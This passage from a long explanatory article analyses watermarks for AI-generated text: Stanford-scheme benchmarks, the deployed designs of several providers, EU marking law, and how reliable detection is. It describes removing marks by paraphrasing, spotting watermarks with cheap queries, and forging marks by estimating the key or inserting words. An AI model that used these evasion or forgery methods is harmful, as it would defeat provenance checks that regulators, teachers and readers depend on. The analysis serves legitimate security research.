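The paraphrasing results probably differ because the tests did. The green list also fell to about 1% in the 2025 benchmark but stayed near 50% in the other, so the 2025 benchmark presumably used more thorough rewriting or texts that were harder to mark. Wu and colleagues found that p-values varied about four times as much after DIPPER as after 30% random replacement, and they advise giving paraphrase tests less weight.

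Their replacement results are hard to reconcile with how the scheme works. Replacing a token should remove little more than that token's own contribution to the EXP-edit score, so detection should decline gradually. Instead, the first 10% of replacements lowered detection by 45 percentage points and the next 20% by only 12. Something other than the edits, such as different settings for the edited texts, may explain much of the first drop. In the other benchmark, Liang and colleagues describe translation as worse for the Stanford scheme than DIPPER, but their table shows the opposite.

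The 2025 benchmark's result for unedited text is easier to believe because it agrees with the Alpaca experiment. In both, the green list at δ = 2 caught more of the text from instruction-tuned models. Distortion can't be the whole reason, because SynthID-Text, which is distortion-free for a single reply, caught 97.3% of the same benchmark's texts. Part of EXP-edit's disadvantage may come from its search. Each extra starting point and permitted skip gives unmarked text another chance to match, so the threshold has to be stricter.

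### Removing, noticing and forging the mark

An attacker who wants to remove the Stanford watermark needs only a paraphrasing model, not the key. In the two benchmarks, between 1% and 91% of texts were still detectable after the paraphraser DIPPER rewrote them, depending on the benchmark and how strongly DIPPER changed the text.

Some attackers only want to know whether a service watermarks its text. In *Black-Box Detection of Language Model Watermarks*, Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues (2024) could detect that a model used ITS or EXP with a key of 256 or 2,048 elements, using 1,000 ordinary queries costing less than $0.30 in total. The attack exploits the limited number of different replies to a prompt, so a longer key makes it harder, but also slows the provider's own watermark detection. They found no sign of a watermark in GPT-4, Claude 3 or Gemini 1.0 Pro. An attacker who detects a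 watermark hasn't removed it, but can use the result to decide which service to avoid and which further attacks to try.

Forgery could do more harm, since it would let someone pass off their own text as the provider's. In *Toward Breaking Watermarks in Distortion-free Large Language Models*, Reynolds, Obitayo and colleagues (2025) estimated the key of a simplified Stanford scheme from marked samples and the model's probabilities, then used it to produce forgeries that passed the detector. The forgeries reached p < 0.05 after about 20 symbols, as quickly as output made with the true key. When 5% of the data was corrupt, they needed more than 45 symbols.

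This is a real weakness in the simplified scheme, but it falls far short of an attack on a working service. The simplified scheme has only two symbols and one number per key element, whereas EXP has a number for every token in the vocabulary. The model was the tiny OPT-125M, and the test with a moving starting point shifted the key by just two places. A provider can also keep its model's probabilities private. Most other work on stealing watermark keys targets the green list, which leaks information through its bias towards certain words, so those results do not carry over to a scheme without that bias.

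Kuditipudi and colleagues expected learning the key to be expensive because of the price of queries. As a defence, they also proposed alternating tokens between their watermark and that of Christ and colleagues. Their own watermark is harder to remove, the other is harder to forge, and a detector could test for either. They did not test the combination.

### Can any watermark resist removal?

A better detector can't solve the removal problem completely. In *Watermarks in the Sand*, Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023) call a watermark strong if no attacker with realistic computing power can erase it without making the text significantly worse. They prove that strong watermarks are impossible under two main assumptions. The attacker must be able to judge whether a text is still a good answer to the prompt, and to make changes that often keep it good and, when repeated, can lead to a wide range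 of other good answers. The theorem applies to every scheme, including future ones. Their attack removed three language-model watermarks, including the green list, with only a minor loss of quality.

The assumptions are plausible for an essay, which has many good versions. They are less plausible for a text with only a few acceptable wordings, but such a text has little watermark potential anyway. Zhang and colleagues expect the assumptions to become easier to satisfy as models improve.

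The Stanford paper, published four months earlier, claims only that evading its watermark takes about as much work as writing the text without the marked model, not that the watermark is strong. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because it shows only that removal is possible, not that it takes less work than writing the text.

Whether the scheme meets this lower standard depends on the user's tools. A student who edits by hand may have to change so much that writing the essay would have been no harder. But a free paraphrasing program lets the student keep the strong model's ideas while a weaker model changes the wording, which takes far less work than writing the essay. The scheme is most likely to meet the standard when a free unmarked model could have written the text just as well, because removing the mark then saves no work. But in that case the user never needed the marked model, and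 the watermark does little to stop anyone who wants to avoid it.

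## Watermarks as evidence of origin in law and in deployed systems

EU law has required AI providers to mark generated text since 2 August 2026, even though a determined user can remove a text watermark. The providers that have published their methods use watermarks that, like the Stanford scheme, do not change the model's output probabilities. The Stanford scheme draws its random numbers from a fixed key sequence, but none of these providers' watermarks does.

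### What EU law requires

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video to mark the output in a machine-readable form and make it detectable as AI-generated or manipulated. The technical solution must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable "as far as this is technically feasible", which gives providers considerable leeway with text. The requirement doesn't apply to systems that only assist with standard editing or don't substantially change the user's input. Systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to comply, and fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker.

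The duty to mark falls on the provider, not the user. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) give homework as an example of purely personal use. A student who has a chatbot write an essay therefore has no duty under the Act to say so, but the chatbot's provider must still mark the essay. Providers based outside the EU have the same duty if they offer their systems in the EU.

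Providers can show compliance by signing the European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026). For most content, the code requires both digitally signed metadata and an imperceptible watermark. A PDF or Word file needs both, but a chat reply can't carry metadata, so it needs only a watermark. Text shorter than 200 tokens needs no watermark, so most of Alpaca's replies in the Stanford experiments would have been exempt.

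Signatories must measure their detectors' error rates on marked and unmarked text of different lengths and kinds. They must also test whether marks survive ordinary changes, such as word substitution, paraphrasing and round-trip translation, and deliberate attempts to remove or copy them. The Code sets no maximum error rate, and providers can rely on their own tests until recognised benchmarks exist. A provider is therefore not automatically in breach if its detector misses most edited texts.

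Signatories must make detection free for most users and, by 2 February 2027, make their detectors work together, for example through a shared service or a public signpost in the text that shows which detector to use. Until then, someone with a text of unknown origin has to try each provider's detector separately.

Rules elsewhere differ on whether they cover text. California's AI Transparency Act, passed in 2024, requires hidden marks in images, video and audio, but not in text. China's labelling rules, in force since September 2025, cover text too. They require visible labels and labels in file metadata but only encourage watermarks. The metadata label is lost when someone copies the words into another document.

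### The designs in use

Google has used its SynthID-Text watermark in Gemini since 2024 and evaluated it on nearly twenty million live responses, according to *Watermarks Without Verification* (2026). SynthID-Text chooses each token by a knockout tournament. The software draws many candidates from the model's next-token distribution, with repeats allowed, and pairs them off. In each round, the key and the preceding tokens determine a 0 or a 1 for every word in the vocabulary. The candidate with the higher number advances, and a random choice breaks ties. If "grey" is paired with "overcast", each is equally likely to have the higher number when averaged over keys, so the match doesn't change the odds of either word being chosen. The detector recomputes the numbers and looks for a surplus of 1s.

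Claude's watermark is a version of this method. Anthropic confirms that the watermark takes its randomness from a key and a few preceding words, but doesn't explain how repeated answers stay varied. The tournament's random candidates and random tie-breaking leave some variety.

OpenAI's textGrain deliberately limits how much the key controls. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee (2026), in *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect*, describe the procedure for each token:

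1. The key and the preceding tokens sort the vocabulary into blocks. They also fill a table of random numbers, with one row per block and several columns, and select one column.
2. The software shifts probability towards blocks with high numbers in that column. It does so in such a way that every block keeps its original probability when averaged over the columns.
3. It draws a block from the shifted probabilities, and then a token from that block according to the model's own odds. These draws use ordinary private randomness.

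An "entropy budget" limits the shift. Entropy measures how uncertain a choice is,

$$H(P) = -\sum_w P_w \log P_w$$

and the selected column may supply at most a fraction β of it. The three weather words, with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, have an entropy of about 1.3 bits. If β were 0.5, the key could determine at most 0.65 bits of the choice. Under the EXP decoder the key determines the whole choice. The part that textGrain leaves to private randomness keeps repeated answers varied.

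However, textGrain's detection is weaker when the model has little choice. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee measure uncertainty as one minus the probability of the most likely token. They prove that if an unedited text becomes a hundred times as long, Aaronson's rule can tolerate an almost hundredfold drop in uncertainty per token, while textGrain with a fixed number of columns can tolerate only an almost tenfold drop. If uncertainty stays constant, both tolerate the same amount of editing in the limit of long texts. They attribute the weaker detection to the limited number of columns rather than the private randomness, since they construct a toy scheme that preserves as much entropy and remains detectable where textGrain does not.

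Mistral and Meta both start from Aaronson's rule. Mistral's *Keyrings and TextOrca*, published on 2 December 2026, describes a provider that holds several sets of keys and secretly picks one set at random for each request. Two identical prompts then usually get different random numbers. Meta's *TextSeal* flips a coin between two keys. Its successor, *TextSeal2* (2026), mixes the keyed random number with a private one, which Mistral also offers as an option. Both numbers are first converted to the bell-curve scale and then combined as

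$$z = ρ\,z_{\text{key}} + \sqrt{1-ρ^2}\;z_{\text{private}}$$

The result follows the same bell curve for any ρ between 0 and 1. It is still uniform when converted back to a number between 0 and 1, so Aaronson's rule still gives each token its correct probability. With ρ = 1 the key fully determines the result, and with ρ = 0 there is no watermark. Mistral's tests used ρ = 0.95.

All these designs preserve each token's probability when averaged over the key. They differ from the Stanford scheme mainly in where they get their random numbers and how they keep repeated answers varied.

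| Design | Source of the random numbers | Source of variety in repeated answers |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford scheme | position in a fixed key sequence | random starting point |
| SynthID-Text (Google, Anthropic) | key and preceding tokens | random candidates and ties |
| textGrain (OpenAI) | key and preceding tokens | limit on the key's influence |
| Keyrings (Mistral) | key and preceding tokens | hidden set of keys for each request |
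| TextSeal (Meta) | key and preceding tokens | coin flip between two keys |
| TextSeal2 (Meta) | key and preceding tokens | private noise |

The industry has settled on context hashing, and no provider in the table aligns text with a key sequence, probably because detection with a long key sequence is slow. Like the Stanford scheme, Keyrings makes a secret random choice for each reply that the detector has to allow for. Mistral's tests used at most 64 options, compared with the 256 starting points that Kuditipudi and colleagues recommend.

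Mistral reports that Keyrings detects 91–95% of 256-token outputs at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, a higher rate than SynthID-Text, textGrain and TextSeal2 achieve at a similar loss of variety. *TextSeal2* reports that textGrain has the best detection at a given level of variety among the designs it considers, but slows generation. Both comparisons come from companies with a competing design.

Context hashing also makes the mark easier to damage. In OpenAI's tests on 400-token passages, its detector found the watermark in 92% of unedited passages, 66% after 10% of the words were replaced and 17% after 25% were replaced. For unedited passages of 200 tokens, the Code's minimum length, the detection rate was about 80% at a target false-positive rate of 1%, as Rijo reports in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (2026).

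Hashing should make detection fall steeply when tokens are replaced. If each random number depended on the three preceding tokens, a position would keep its signal only if its own token and those three all survived. Replacing a random 25% of tokens would then leave the signal intact at only 0.75⁴, or 32%, of positions, compared with 75% for a key sequence. The Stanford scheme might hold up better in this test, but nobody has published a direct comparison on OpenAI's models, and the 2023 experiments used models whose less predictable output left far more room for a watermark.

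### From a mark to an author

Suppose a teacher runs an essay through a provider's detector, which finds a mark. To conclude that the provider's model wrote the essay, the teacher has to assume that:

1. the provider really applies this mark to its model's text;
2. the match didn't arise by chance;
3. nobody forged the mark or transferred it from other text;
4. the model wrote the essay and did not just edit or translate it.

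The teacher has to trust the provider on the first assumption. *Watermarks Without Verification* points out that no outsider can currently verify what Google and Anthropic say about their deployments. Under the Code, regulators can request test records and access to the system. Anyone who submits a text can also ask for a digitally signed copy of the result, which proves what the detector reported but not that the result was correct.

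The risk of a chance match depends on how many of the tested texts carry a mark. Take 10,000 texts, of which 1,000 are marked, and a false-positive rate of 1%. The detector wrongly flags 90 of the 9,000 unmarked texts. OpenAI's detection rates then give the following results:

| Words replaced | Marked texts flagged | Unmarked texts flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 920 | 90 | 91% |
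| 10% | 660 | 90 | 88% |
| 25% | 170 | 90 | 65% |

Editing removes correct flags without adding false ones, so the remaining flags are less trustworthy. Flags are also less trustworthy when marked texts are rare. If only 100 of the 10,000 texts were marked and nobody had edited them, there would be 92 correct flags and 99 false ones. A stricter threshold helps a great deal. At a false-positive rate of 0.1% and the same 92% detection, 99% of flags would be correct in the original example. Checking texts with several providers' detectors increases false positives. If ten detectors each have an independent 1% false-positive rate, about 10% of human texts will trigger at least one.

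Someone can forge watermarked text by inserting the word "not" into a genuinely marked paragraph, which reverses its meaning and leaves the mark almost intact. This doesn't require a key-stealing attack like the one Reynolds and colleagues demonstrated. A more robust watermark makes such forgery easier because it survives more changes. If a mark can survive the replacement of 40% of the words, someone other than the model may have chosen those words. Robustness helps show that a model was involved, but it weakens the case that the model wrote any particular sentence.

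The assumption about editing is the weakest. Anthropic says its watermark can't distinguish text that Claude wrote from text that Claude heavily edited. If Claude corrects only the grammar, it may add too few words for the watermark to be detected. If it translates an essay, it chooses every word, so the translation carries a full watermark even though a person wrote the original. A student who writes in Polish and asks Claude for an English version may therefore get the same detection result as one who asks Claude for the whole essay. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) raises the same problem for press officers who use Claude to clean up or translate their own drafts.

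A detected watermark supports only the conclusion that the model probably produced much of the wording. That can justify asking a student how they produced an essay, but it can't by itself establish cheating, especially if the rules allow using a model for translation or editing.

### What a missing mark shows

A negative result can be even less informative. In the example with 25% of the words replaced, the detector misses 830 marked texts and correctly passes 8,910 unmarked ones, so a negative result lowers the chance that a text is marked only from 10% to 8.5%. With unedited texts, the chance would fall to 0.9%, but the person running the test usually doesn't know whether anyone has edited the text.

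Even a perfect detector would identify only one provider's marked text. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists other gaps, including short passages, text mixed into other writing and text from before a model supported marking. Six of Anthropic's older models may not mark text reliably if a developer changes the settings that control how randomly the model picks words.

The gap is larger for models whose weights, the numbers learned in training, can be downloaded. The software that samples tokens adds all the watermarks described here, so anyone who downloads the weights can generate unmarked text with ordinary sampling software.

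EU law only partly closes this gap. The European Commission's guidelines apply the marking duty to open-source AI systems, such as a finished chatbot, but not to a model released on its own. The Commission only encourages developers of such models to build in marking. A company that turns such a model into a chatbot under its own name must mark the output, but this requirement does not address someone who runs the model privately and publishes the text.

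### The dispute over mandatory marking

The European Commission defends the transparency rules as a way to reduce deception, fraud and manipulation at scale, and to help people make informed decisions about what they read. These goals don't require a watermark that is impossible to remove. The think tank Brookings argues that a realistic aim is to make evasion harder, so that people can identify most AI-generated content, and that watermarks will be of limited use when the stakes are high. On this view, the mandate can be worthwhile even if careful cheats always evade detection, because many people will publish a chatbot's reply unedited.

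*Watermarks Without Verification* groups users' complaints about Claude's watermark into four claims: it lowers quality, it secretly identifies people, it is too easy to remove to be useful, and it is impossible to escape. The last two can both be true, but for different people. Someone with a paraphrasing program can remove the mark, while someone who openly uses Claude to translate a letter may never think to remove it and has no setting to turn it off.

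The evidence on quality favours the providers. Google found no significant difference between users' ratings of marked and unmarked replies, as expected from a method that preserves the probability of each word, though such ratings don't measure variety across repeated answers. Anthropic says that neither the watermark nor its key contains anything about the user. The mathematics doesn't guarantee this, because a provider could give each customer a separate key, so users again depend on assurances they can't check.

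Another objection concerns the law's reach. Anthropic says it marks Claude's text worldwide because it has no durable way to limit marking by region. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about language models, describes the argument that a provider must mark all its text because it can't know where any of it will end up. He finds the rule too strict and compares it to banning a drug in the United States because someone might export it to the EU, where it isn't approved. He thinks the exporter should be liable.

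The guidelines partly address his point, since incidental or unforeseeable use in the EU should not by itself bind a foreign provider that doesn't offer its system there. This doesn't help users outside the EU whose provider does offer its system there, but such a provider still has options other than marking all text worldwide. OpenAI announced in October 2026 that it would start by marking ChatGPT and Codex text in the EU and let developers who use its models through the API opt in.

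The sharpest disagreement is over who may use the detectors. The European Commission's Code normally requires public access to detectors if the public may see the content. But for free-form text, providers may restrict watermark detection to verified experts, such as regulators, journalists, researchers and educational organisations, until more reliable methods exist. Anthropic's detector is in private preview for such groups and for some businesses with their own legal duties. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* describes text watermarking as an early technology with significant limitations, and the company is giving researchers access first.

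There are good reasons to restrict access to the detector. A layperson could easily misread a flag, as the base-rate example shows, and an evader with unlimited access could keep editing a text until the mark disappeared. But the restriction conflicts with the Code's own standard of effectiveness, which is that people can access and understand the results. A school may also qualify for access while the student it accuses does not. The school could reduce this imbalance by showing the student the signed result and the detector's error rates for texts of that length.
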